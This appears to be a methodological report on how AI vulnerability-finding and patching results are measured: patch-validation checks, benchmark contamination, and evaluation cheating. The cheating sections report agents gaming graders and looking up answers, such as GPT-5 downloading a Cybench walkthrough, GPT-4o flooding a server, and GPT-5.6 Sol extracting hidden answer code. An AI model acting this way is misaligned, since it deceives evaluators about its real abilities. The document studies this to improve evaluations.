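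Together, the three models flagged 121 distinct potential issues. Only one issue was flagged by all three models, 100 were flagged by just one, and the other 20 apparently by two. Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, concludes that asking which model is best is "the wrong question", because a defender who relies on one model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another.

The lack of overlap has two mundane explanations. The 121 are potential issues, and there is no reason to expect different models to produce the same false alarms. Also, each model ran once, and a single run misses much of what a model can find.

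Some numbers illustrate the second point. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan tested several models on a Linux flaw that he had found by hand. OpenAI's o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*. If a program had many flaws and a model had an 8% chance of finding each one in any run, two runs would together find about 15% of the flaws, but only 0.64% would turn up in both. About 4% of the flaws found would be shared, even though the same model did both runs. Echo would need to run each model several times and compare each model's overlap with itself to its overlap with the others before concluding that the models tend to find different flaws.

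The time and money spent also varied widely. "Passes" in this table are findings that survived Echo's automatic PoC test.

| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 25 | 8 | 9 |
| Running time | 198 minutes | 24 minutes | 174 minutes |
| Cost | $303 | $30 | $22 |
| Passes per hour | 7.6 | 20 | 3.1 |
| Cost per pass | $12.12 | $3.75 | $2.44 |

Mythos leads on the count, Sol on speed and GLM on cost. Sol would have had 66 passes if it had kept up its pace for as long as Mythos ran, but we can't know whether it would have. The costs depend on Echo's own terms of access, so the cost ranking might differ for another buyer. Some of the 42 passes may also be the same flaw credited to different models.

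Severity ratings also affected the count. Echo tested only findings rated High or Critical, which cut 152 findings to 74, and removing duplicates left 55. But raters can disagree completely about the same flaw. GLM rated one flaw in a very popular package Critical, Mythos rated it High, and the automatic validation rated it Low, while Sol considered it documented behaviour, not a flaw. When a model's own rating decides whether a finding is tested, a model that exaggerates severity gets more of its findings tested, and so more chances to raise its count, while a cautious model loses real finds. Mythos lost a previously known flaw this way, because it rated the flaw Medium and Echo never tested it. Using one fixed rater for every model would remove this problem, even if the rater were not very good.

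### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Evaluators can also use the overlap between two searches to estimate the unknown total number of vulnerabilities. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose model A finds 40 real flaws in a program, and model B, searching separately, finds 30. Ten flaws are on both lists. B found 10 of A's 40, or a quarter. If B finds a quarter of all flaws, its 30 finds are a quarter of the total, which must be 120:

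```
estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) / shared finds
                = (40 × 30) / 10
                = 120
```

Together, the two models found 60 distinct flaws, so about 60 remain undiscovered. The estimate also gives each model's recall, 33% for A and 25% for B, which cannot be calculated by checking their reports alone.

The formula works only under assumptions that software often breaks:

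- The code stays the same between the two searches. If the maintainers patch some of A's finds before B starts, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high.
- Every find is real. If 10 of A's finds and 6 of B's were false alarms, all of them outside the overlap, the estimate would drop to 30 × 24 / 10 = 72.
- The analysts recognise the same flaw when two models describe it differently.
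- The searches are independent, so that a flaw on A's list is no more likely than any other to be on B's.
- For at least one of the models, every flaw is equally easy to find.

The estimate is furthest off when the last assumption fails. Suppose the program contains 40 easy flaws and 400 hard ones. Models A and B each find 20 of the easy ones, and 10 of these are the same. A also finds 20 of the hard ones and B finds 10, with probably none or one in common. The lists again have 40 and 30 entries and about 10 in common, so the formula gives 120, but the true total is 440. Language models are trained on much the same public code and write-ups, so the same flaws are probably easy for them. An estimate from two of them is therefore best read as a lower limit, provided that people have confirmed the finds.

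Small overlaps make the result unstable too. With 7 shared finds the estimate would be 171, and with 13 it would be 92.

HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to report flaws, uses a related method in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, based on two passes over the same code. In its invented example, an AI system finds 800 flaws, and a second pass of equal effort finds 720 more. The number found fell by 10%, so the first pass must have removed 10% of the flaws, and the total is 8,000. This method is even more sensitive to small changes in the counts than the overlap method. Finding 760 flaws on the second pass instead of 720 would double the estimate to 16,000. The method also depends on the two passes being equal in effort, which raises all the difficulties of matching budgets.

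The Linux run could be used to measure recall more directly. Maintainers fixed 61 of OpenAI's 948 flaws during the ten days of the work, apparently on their own. Someone could estimate the pipeline's recall by listing every root flaw that the maintainers fixed in the same code over those days and calculating the share that was also on OpenAI's list. If there were 100 such flaws, for example, the estimate would be 61%. It would apply only to the sort of flaw that other people find, but OpenAI could publish it without revealing any unpatched flaws.

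### False leads

An agent that searches a large program spends much of its budget investigating code that turns out to be safe, so the count also depends on how much safe code looks dangerous. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues, who cited Anthropic's 500 flaws, measured this effect by planting false leads.

They first studied 300 runs in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash looked for flaws in open-source projects. In an average run, the agent formed 32 suspicions and began to check 24, but it abandoned 63% of its checks, so it completed about nine. Checking took 74% of the running time, and checking one suspicion took 11 times as long as forming one.

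The team then built decoys, harmless code that looks like a known type of vulnerability. The dangerous line in a decoy runs only if the input solves an equation with no solution. In one version, the program squares the input, divides by a huge number N and tests whether the remainder equals a number A. The defender makes N by multiplying two secret primes and picks an A that can never be the remainder. Anyone who knows the primes can quickly confirm that the dangerous line will never run. An agent that sees only N and A faces a problem that mathematicians believe is too hard to solve in practice, so it can keep trying inputs until its budget runs out.

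Five models found between 38.7% and 60.4% fewer real flaws across 33 projects when the code contained decoys and budgets were unchanged. They spent roughly a third to a half of their running time on the decoys. Warning an agent that there might be decoys helped little. The warned agent still found 37.2% fewer real flaws than an agent given the same warning about code without decoys.

When comparing developers, this means the same model on the same budget can produce very different counts on two programs with equally many real flaws. Few programs contain deliberate decoys, but old and complicated code has many accidental ones, such as a missing check in a function that no outside input can reach.

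Finding the Linux candidates cost OpenAI $139 each and reproducing them cost about $32 each, which seems to contradict the finding that checking is the expensive part. OpenAI probably draws the line between finding and checking differently. Its agents probably did a lot of checking while they read the code, and dropped weak suspicions before they reached the list of 2,308, whereas Zhang and colleagues count all such work as checking. A developer that counts more checking as discovery will report a more expensive and more precise discovery stage, even if its system works the same way. Precision and cost can therefore be compared only when they are measured from the start of the search to the same kind of confirmed flaw.

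## When does a patch count as a valid fix?

No practical test can confirm that a patch removes the flaw and keeps the rest of the program working for every possible input, so developers test some inputs and call the patches that pass "validated" or "successful". Adding more checks can cut the pass rate by almost half, so two developers' patching scores are comparable only if both used the same checks.

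### Six checks and what each one misses

| Check, from weakest to strongest | What a bad patch can do and still pass |
|---|---|
| The code builds | Leave the flaw untouched |
| The original PoC no longer crashes the program | Block that one input, or delete the feature it used |
| Related crashing inputs no longer crash it either | Break the program for ordinary users |
| The project's existing tests pass | Break behaviour that no test covers |
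| Output on harmless inputs matches that of a reference fix | Go wrong on inputs that the tester didn't try |
| A maintainer accepts the patch | Contain a mistake that the maintainer also missed |

A patch has to pass all of these checks, because it can fail an earlier one and still pass a later one. For example, a patch that changes nothing passes every test the program already passed.

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of flaws in C and C++ programs, checks only that the patched program compiles and that the original proof of concept (PoC) no longer triggers the sanitizer. The agent has the PoC while it works, so it can keep changing the code until the crash goes away.

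Checking whether the PoC still crashes the patched program can mislead if the PoC fails to run for an unrelated reason, such as a time-out, and the tester mistakes the missing crash for a fix. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) guards against this by running the PoC on the original program, on the patched program, and again after removing the patch, when the crash should return. All 23 patches in that study passed. The paper adds that this test doesn't measure correctness or acceptance by maintainers, and that it relied on the agent's own record of the runs.

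A patch that stops one attack may still allow a slightly different one. The Java library plexus-utils, which can unpack archives, once let a malicious archive write files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 its developers added a check that each file's path begins with the folder's path. But the path of a neighbouring folder called "photos_old" also begins with the path of "photos", so an archive unpacked into "photos" could still write files into "photos_old". The developers closed that gap more than nine years later.

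*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that testers should try new attacks on every patch. In its system, one agent writes a patch and another looks for a new exploit of the same flaw. Across 101 known flaws, the attacking agent found a new exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the first one.

Existing tests catch some patches that break the program, but they barely separate strong models from weak ones. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) ran three Claude models on 112 old bugs. They also used what they call a developer's test, which the project's programmers had added with their own fix.

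| Model | Original PoC stopped | Existing tests passed | Developer's test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

One of the bugs was in range(), a PHP function that builds a list of values between two endpoints. It crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. A patch that rejects every mixture of types stops the crash and passes all the old tests. But PHP is supposed to accept some mixtures, such as a number and a digit in quotation marks, so the patch fails the developer's test, which checks that these still work.

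In Le and colleagues' results, the PoC rate rose by 12.5 percentage points from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, and the developer's-test rate rose by 16.9. These figures don't support their conclusion that models are getting better at stopping PoCs much faster than at writing patches that developers would accept. The figures do show that the PoC check hides differences between good models. Opus 4.7 beat Sonnet 4.5 by 5.4 points on PoCs and by 12.5 on developers' tests.

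Comparing a patched program with a reference fix can catch changes that no test covers, but a difference isn't always an error. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of general bug fixing, reports an audit of 877 patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Running all the projects' own tests exposed 68 as wrong, while comparing the patches' behaviour with that of the reference fixes flagged 260. People examined 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but couldn't decide about the other 51. It may be unclear what the program should do with an unusual input, or the reference fix may have changed something by accident.

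Human review can find problems in a patch that stops the PoC. In *CodeMechanic* (2026), reviewers read 51 such patches. A third broke something the program was meant to do, and another third stopped the reported fault but left related problems that the developers had fixed. Only 17 matched the developers' repair. This kind of review is usually reliable but too laborious for large backlogs, according to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026). It can also fail, as it did with plexus-utils. Iranmanesh and colleagues found 14 gaps that official fixes had left open and that the projects later closed.

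### The mruby flaw

A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows how a patch can stop a crash without correcting the underlying mistake. In mruby, a compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. The compiler passes up to 14 values to a function individually, but packs 15 or more into a list. The virtual machine uses the number of values to determine which form they are in.

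The flaw, CVE-2022-1276, was a miscount in the compiler. Some calls carry two extra values, so the compiler should start packing values into a list when there are 13 ordinary ones, but one of its checks used 14. A call with exactly 13 therefore passed 15 separate values. The virtual machine treats a count of 15 as a sign that the values are in a list, so it used one of the values as the list's address and read memory it shouldn't have.

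The crash report points only to the virtual machine, where the program failed. mruby's developers traced the problem back to the compiler and corrected its packing rule. *PatchBench* describes an agent that instead added a check at the point of the crash, so that the virtual machine stops if the value isn't a list. The PoC no longer crashes the program, and SEC-bench would count the patch as a success.

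But the compiler still miscounts. Other routines in the virtual machine read their values the same way without the new check, so a similar call still makes the program read the wrong memory. And if the first loose value is a real list, it passes the check and the program silently computes with the wrong values. Testing related PoCs could expose the unguarded routines, but only comparing outputs would reveal the silent error.

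Patches often add a check at the point where the program crashed. On SEC-bench, 81% of the patches from Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function in the crash report's stack trace. In 92 of the 300 tasks, the software's developers had fixed the bug outside those functions, but 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks still changed one of them.

### Did the agents remember the answers?

When Lee and colleagues published SEC-bench in June 2025, the best agent patched 34.0% of its 200 flaws. By September 2026, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of an enlarged set of 300. Models had improved a great deal, but the flaws and their fixes are public, so the answers may have been in a model's training data.

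The PatchBench team, at the University of Maryland, measured how closely agents' patches resembled the developers' own. Their score combines four kinds of overlap:

```
similarity = 0.3 × matching sequences of code words
           + 0.3 × the same, with extra weight on keywords
           + 0.2 × matching code structure
           + 0.2 × matching flow of data between variables
```

The score ignores comments and the wording of error messages. The team counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75. They first had three researchers judge pairs of patches by eye. In a fresh sample of 100 tasks, every pair above the threshold was substantially similar. The table gives the share of patches that scored above 0.75.

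| Model and harness | Model alone, SEC-bench | Agent, SEC-bench | Agent, PatchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% | 0.9% |

On SEC-bench, about 25% of the agents' patches closely resembled the software developers' own, compared with 11% when the models worked without a harness. The researchers suspect that agents recall more because they see more of the surrounding code.

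There are at least two other explanations. Many flaws have one obvious repair, such as a missing limit on a number, and an agent that can explore the code and test its work should find it more often than a model that can't. The agents may also have looked up the fix. Le and colleagues found that SEC-bench supplies each program with its full history, including the later fix, which an agent could read unless the tester had removed it.

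The team altered PatchBench's code to keep models from relying on memory, and the rates there were near zero. But memory may not explain the whole difference. PatchBench's flaws are also harder to locate, so agents are less likely to reach the developers' solution by reasoning. About 40% of the patches there changed entirely different places from the reference patch. The 25% figure is therefore good evidence that SEC-bench scores are an unreliable measure of reasoning, but it doesn't measure how much the models remembered.

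### How PatchBench works

*PatchBench* has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. The team started from known flaws in public code and kept those whose fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. They then moved each flaw into the newest version of the program that would still accept it, by applying the developers' fix in reverse. Next they rewrote the surrounding code, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops, so that the developers' fix would no longer apply. Finally, they inspected every fix, discarded tasks where it missed the real cause, and removed unrelated changes from the remaining fixes. In one discarded task, the fix only changed the format of the test input, which stopped the PoC from working.

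To check patches, the team ran two fuzzers for ten minutes each on every flawed program. One explored inputs close to the original PoC and typically found 33 more crashing inputs per flaw. The other searched more widely and typically found four. A patch must stop all of these crashes. On harmless inputs, it must cause no new sanitizer errors and produce the same output as the reference fix. It must also pass every working unit test that the reference fix passes.

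The team ran 11 agents for about $6,500 in total, all with web search off and reasoning set to medium. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck took the top three places in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The last column gives each agent's rank on the original PoC, then its rank on all checks together.

| Agent | Original PoC | More PoCs | All checks | Rank |
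|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 3 → 1 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% | 1 → 2 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 2 → 3 |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% | 6 → 4 |
| OpenHands, Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% | 5 → 5 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 8 → 6 |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% | 9 → 7 |
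| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 4 → 8 |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% | 7 → 9 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% | 10 → 10 |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 11 → 11 |

The top three agents scored above 97% when their patches were tested only against the original proof-of-concept exploit (PoC). Their scores fell to 75–82% when the team added more PoCs, and to a little over half when it also checked the patched program's behaviour. On average, agents stopped 83.1% of the original PoCs but passed all checks on 45.3% of tasks, so testing only the original PoC gave a score 1.83 times as high as running every check.

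### Does the choice of check change the ranking?

The ranking of agents changes with the checks a patch must pass, though some of the movement in the table is chance. Codex rose from third on PoCs to first on all checks, but the top three agents were within two tasks of one another on PoCs and within five on all checks.

GPT-5's fall from fourth to eighth partly reflects a real difference. Its exact place means little, because it finished only one task behind Buttercup and four behind Gemini 3.5 Flash. But its gap to Codex grew from two tasks on PoCs alone (205 to 207) to 36 on all checks (90 to 126). A developer that reported only PoC results could have presented GPT-5 as nearly equal to GPT-5.6 Sol.

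A reader can't correct a rival's PoC score by dividing it by the average inflation of 1.83 times, because the inflation ranges from 1.57 times for RoboDuck to 2.27 times for GPT-5. That correction would put both Codex and GPT-5 at about 53%, when their actual scores are 59% and 42%. The average is also likely to be too high for ordinary flaws, because PatchBench contains only flaws that need fixing somewhere other than where the program crashes, and only 92 of 300 SEC-bench tasks were like that.

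Comparing a patch's outputs with those of the reference fix matters even when a tester has many PoCs and a test suite. Without this check, scores would have been 8.1 points higher on average. The PatchBench team read the 18 Codex patches that had failed only this check and judged all 18 to be wrong. This suggests that the check isn't too strict, although reviewers in the 877-patch audit often couldn't decide.

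The team's manual review found that about 7% of the Codex and Atlantis patches that passed every check fixed the root cause only partially. For Codex, the count appears to be 9 of 126.

PatchBench also shows that the harness can change a model's score a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2% of tasks in Codex and 58.2% in OpenHands, but 42.7% in Buttercup and 29.6% in RoboDuck. Runs in the last two often failed for reasons unrelated to the model's skill, such as Buttercup's search tool sometimes not finding the relevant code, or RoboDuck ending a run when a patch failed to apply. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 4.8 by 10.3 points when both ran in OpenHands, but by 2.4 points when each ran in its own developer's harness.

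### Was Atlantis's larger budget unfair?

PatchBench allowed every agent except Atlantis $5 per task. Atlantis runs on four computers at once, and they can't share a running total of spending, so the team gave each computer its own $5, for a maximum of $20 per task. The team says Atlantis's result isn't directly comparable with the others.

In this case the extra money probably didn't affect the main conclusion. The team reran three agents with a cap of $25 and recorded their scores at every $5. Codex rose from 59.2% to 61.5% by $15 and then stopped improving. Claude Code gained 1.4 points and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 2.3. Atlantis also finished almost 11 points behind Codex despite having a larger budget, so the difference in budget can't explain Codex's lead.

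Atlantis's lead over the agents just below it is less secure. It beat OpenHands running Opus 4.8 by 0.5 points, or about one task, and a larger budget added more than that for each of the three agents in the rerun. Nobody tested Atlantis with a total budget of $5, so the two are best treated as tied.

A fair test caps total spending across every computer and sub-agent working on a task. If a system can't enforce a shared cap, the tester can give the other systems the same total, which would have been $20 here.

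### The AIxCC patches

Wrong patches also passed automatic checks at AIxCC, whose final took place in August 2025. PatchBench reports, citing a study of the contest, that 16% to 38% of patches from Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, and from Claude Code were semantically wrong, meaning they left the cause of the bug in place or changed what the program does. The study (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, in *SoK*) shows that the low and high figures come from different settings.

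The 16% comes from the contest itself. Atlantis had to find flaws on its own before it could patch them, and it lost points for wrong patches. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes how the organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from all seven teams and also inspected patches by hand. They accepted 31 of the 37 patches they counted from Atlantis. Buttercup, which came second, had 19 of 24 accepted, so 21% of its patches were wrong.

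The 38% comes from a laboratory test that Zhang and colleagues ran separately. They gave Claude Code the crashing input and the crash report for each of the contest's 63 flaws. It was allowed up to three patches in each of three runs, with no penalty for mistakes. Two experts judged 20 of the 53 patches that passed the automatic checks to be wrong. MultiRetrieval, one of the agents inside Atlantis, did worse when it ran alone in the same test, with 26 of its 57 passing patches judged wrong.

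Some of these errors would be hard to catch automatically. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colours. Others stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations without fixing its cause.

The gap between 16% and 38% is therefore weak evidence that Atlantis wrote more careful patches than Claude Code. Atlantis could hold back doubtful patches, and the flaws it found may have been easier to fix. Its error rate also depends on what counts as a patch. *ATLANTIS* (2025) reports that 42 flaws had a patch that passed the team's internal tests and that the organisers gave points for 31. By that count, the error rate is 26% rather than 16%, though the difference may arise because the organisers left out duplicates.

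A low error rate can also come from submitting very little. The team Shellphish had no wrong patches, but it submitted only 11 that counted. Atlantis had six wrong patches but fixed almost three times as many flaws as Shellphish. Developers should publish the number of correct patches along with the error rate.

### Hints, leaks and broken tests

Two AI developers can use the same checks and still get different scores because one agent received more help. Le and colleagues measured this with Sonnet 4.0. When they told the agent how to build and test C and C++ programs, the share of PoCs it stopped rose from 72% to 92%. The share of tasks on which it passed the software developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, or two tasks out of 25.

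The form of the PoC matters as well, so a test description is incomplete if it says only that the agent had a PoC. For Go programs, the PoC was short, readable code, and showing it to the agent raised the PoC rate from 69.4% to 95.2%. For C and C++, where most PoCs were files of raw data, showing the agent the PoC made no difference.

Leaked fixes can be hard to spot. In one run, the agent searched the web, downloaded the official patch and followed it. In another, it found an earlier version of the same fix in the project's history. Both patches passed the developer's test, so even a strong test can't distinguish a fix the agent worked out from one it copied.

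Errors in the test set-up can also cause a good patch to fail. One agent fixed a flaw correctly and improved the project's test file, but the grader then couldn't make its own edits to the same lines and recorded a failure. Such collisions affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run. They are more likely when an agent writes its own tests, so they could lower one developer's score more than another's.

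### What developers should publish

The results for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on PatchBench's 213 tasks show how much room the word "validated" leaves:

| What the patch had to do | Patches | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the original PoC | 207 | 97% |
| Stop the related PoCs too | 174 | 82% |
| Also keep the program's behaviour | 126 | 59% |
| Also survive the team's manual review | 117 | 55% |

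A developer could call any of these numbers its count of validated patches. To make the claim comparable, it should publish:

- The number of tasks attempted and the number of patches left after each check. The same applies outside benchmarks, for example to the 948 patches that OpenAI's agents wrote for Linux.
- Which checks the agent could run while it worked, and which the tester kept back.
- How the tester produced the extra PoCs and harmless inputs, and how many there were for each flaw.
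- The source of the reference fix, and whether anyone confirmed that it removes the cause.
- Everything the agent received, including build instructions, the form of the PoC, web access and the project's history.
- The total budget per task, added up across all parallel parts of the system.
- How many patches people reviewed, how they chose them, and how many they judged right, wrong or uncertain.
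- The reasons for failures, with errors in the test set-up listed separately from bad patches.

Developers can publish most of this without revealing an unpatched flaw. They should withhold the PoCs until users have had time to install the fix, but an outside reviewer could inspect a random sample in confidence. If maintainers have already seen the patches, the developer should also report how many they accepted, rejected, changed or have not yet responded to.

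## What can public and internal benchmarks each show about rival models?

If a developer uses a public benchmark to compare its model with a rival's, outsiders can rerun the test and look for mistakes, but the tasks and answers may be in either model's training data. An internal benchmark lowers that risk by keeping its tasks secret, but outsiders then can't check whether the test was fair or worked properly.

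### Does the model recognise the program?

Agents' patches on SEC-bench resembled the official ones, which was one possible sign of contamination, meaning that the tasks or their answers were in a model's training data. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, tested for contamination in vulnerability discovery by hiding which program the agent was examining.

The AnonVul benchmark contains 132 flaws that became public between January 2025 and March 2026. All are business-logic flaws, in which the program runs normally but allows something its own rules forbid. For example, Graylog, a program for managing system logs, let ordinary users create access tokens, which work like passwords, for their own accounts, but a flaw also let them create one for an administrator's account. Nothing crashes when this happens, so the grader has to check who asked for the token and whose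 account it opens.

To anonymise Graylog, the team renamed it "operations-console", changed the web address for creating tokens and disguised 13 other details. They left the roles, permissions and workflows alone because an agent needs those to work out who may do what. They also checked that a known exploit still worked on the disguised program and failed on a patched copy.

Yang and colleagues then compared six agents on 20 of the flaws, with and without the source code. The agents succeeded in 51 of 240 attempts (21.25%) when the software's identity was hidden and in 98 of another 240 (40.83%) when it was visible. One program, Copyparty, accounts for 10 of the 47 extra successes.

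When the agents could see the program's name, they drew on prior knowledge in 31.3% of attempts and on knowledge of vulnerabilities in 24.2%, so the increase doesn't mean that they had memorised half their answers. Some of the rest was familiarity with how a well-known program works, which a real attacker would use too. The hidden-identity score is a better guide to how an agent would do on a company's in-house software, which it can't have read about. The visible score is closer to real conditions for famous programs, but it includes successes that came from recalling flaws that are already public.

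Contamination distorts a ranking only if it helps one model more than another, which is likely when the models' training data end at different dates. A model trained on data up to mid-2026 could have been trained on reports of all 132 flaws, none of which would appear in data ending in 2024. A public test of past flaws therefore tends to favour the developer that released its model last.

Results also depend on the information given to the agent. Across all 132 flaws, access to the source code raised the pooled discovery rate from 11.11% to 18.06% and reversed the order of two rivals. Without the source, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 found 21 flaws and Codex with GPT-5.4 found 15. With the source, Codex found 33 and Claude Code found 28. Each agent had one attempt per flaw in each setting, limited to 20 minutes and $5, so chance could explain gaps this small.

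### Looked-up answers and fooled graders

An agent can also find the answer during the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating and published its findings in late 2025. In their overview, Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, in which an agent finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

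In one Cybench run that CAISI describes, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for the secret string and submitted it. This can happen even if the model finished training before the puzzle existed. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by exploiting a particular flaw. It instead sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success.

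At least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench records and 4.8% of its CVE-Bench records contained a success achieved by cheating. Those rates would rarely change a ranking, but Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) later found a much higher rate in *Every Model Cheats*. They ran 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles and gave every agent a web search tool. They checked each record with an AI judge and a program that looked for suspicious commands, and people settled the doubtful cases.

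Without a rule against cheating, the agents passed 210 of 506 attempts (41.5%), but only 132 of those passes (26.1% of attempts) showed no sign of cheating. The other 78 passes are about 15% of all attempts, about fifty times CAISI's share. The search tool and the newer models probably explain much of the difference. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted a pass as cheated if the agent had tried to cheat at any point, even if the cheating didn't produce the answer.

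The study also varied the instructions. The table shows how two rival models did on the 23 puzzles.

| Instructions | Opus 4.8, all passes | Opus 4.8, clean passes | GPT-5.5, all passes | GPT-5.5, clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule about cheating | 19 | 8 | 19 | 15 |
| A rule against looking up or reading out answers | 20 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| A longer list of banned actions, with automatic failure for breaking it | 14 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

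With no rule, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 tie on all passes, and GPT-5.5 leads by seven on clean passes. Opus 4.8 leads by three under the simple rule and trails by two under the strict rule. Each model made only one attempt per puzzle, so the gaps of three and two could be due to chance.

The 8 clean passes badly understate what Opus 4.8 can do, since it solved 20 puzzles without cheating when prompted to. Counting cheated passes as failures has the same weakness as counting refusals as failures, because the agent may have been able to solve the puzzle properly but never tried. It is better to state the rule, enforce it and report violations separately.

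Eight models together still produced 11 cheated passes under the strict instructions, so a rule in the prompt isn't enough by itself to prevent cheating. CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it now limits internet use in its cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. It also tells agents on CVE-Bench that they must use the flaw described and that disabling the server any other way counts as a failure.

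AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on some cyber tasks, at rates that varied between models with no clear link to capability. When asked about their own cheating, models called it wrong less than half the time, so testers have to read the records.

### How one grading rule moved a result from 11 hours to 270

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is like AISI's 80% horizon but for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same harness, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The tasks were in software engineering and related work, but cheating would be the same problem in a cyber test.

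| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

A rival with a 30-hour horizon would be far ahead of Sol under METR's usual rule but far behind it under either of the other two. The choice of rule matters this much partly because the longest tasks influence the estimate most, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of those tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. If a developer published only one of them without stating the rule behind it, readers couldn't tell how much it depended on that rule.

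### When top scores stop separating models

Public tests also become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. When Cybench came out in 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of its puzzles without help, according to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. Less than two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on the 35 puzzles that Anthropic runs, according to hugobowne's notes on *Cybench*.

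The tie doesn't show that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 are equally capable. Mythos Preview was far better at exploiting Firefox flaws. A perfect score shows only that a model can handle the hardest task in the set, so two models with perfect scores can still differ greatly on harder tasks.

A test can be saturated well below 100% if some tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code. If the figure is 65%, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the flaws but 27% of those that allow it.

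When models score close to the highest achievable score, a small error in estimating that maximum can greatly change how they compare. Suppose two models score 90% and 94%. If every task is solvable, they fail 10% and 6% of them, so the weaker model fails about 1.7 times as often. If 5% of the tasks are faulty and neither model passes them, the models fail about 5% and 1% of the sound tasks, a fivefold difference. A small gap may also come from tuning. The security company depthfirst warns that the difference between 90% and 95% on CyberGym may reflect work on that benchmark more than better security skills. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports a claim by the co-founder of Armadin, which sells automated attack testing, that extra training and human expertise took its agents past every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. This is the company's own account,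 but it suggests that a top public score may be weak evidence of a model's capability.

Saturation was worst among benchmarks for vulnerability discovery. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. AnonVul is now one, at least for business-logic flaws, since the best agent tested on it succeeded in only 23% of attempts.

### What a developer can change in its own test

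A developer can keep an internal test hard by writing new tasks, but it also controls which results readers see. Suppose its new model and a rival's are equal on ten tests, and chance gives each measured gap a standard deviation of 5 points. The most favourable of the ten gaps will average about 8 points. If the developer published only that test, it would seem to have a clear lead, even though every number it reported was accurate. The best protection is to publish a list of planned tests before the results are in.

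The choice of scale can also exaggerate a gap between models. XBOW, a security company with an internal test of web exploits, reported success odds, meaning successes divided by failures. A model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4, and one that succeeds 90% of the time has odds of 9, so the second model's bar on a chart of odds is more than twice as tall. Epoch AI converted the odds back into success rates but couldn't confirm any further details of the test with XBOW.

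Tests can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI ran a set of capture-the-flag puzzles in an "original" set-up for o3 and earlier models and a "refactored" one for GPT-5 and later models. A difference between o3's score and GPT-5's therefore reflects both the change of model and the change of test. The direction of the error isn't obvious. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post on ddkang's newsletter, reports that closing two loopholes in the benchmark lowered agents' success rates, so a better model could score lower on the new version than an older model did on the old one.

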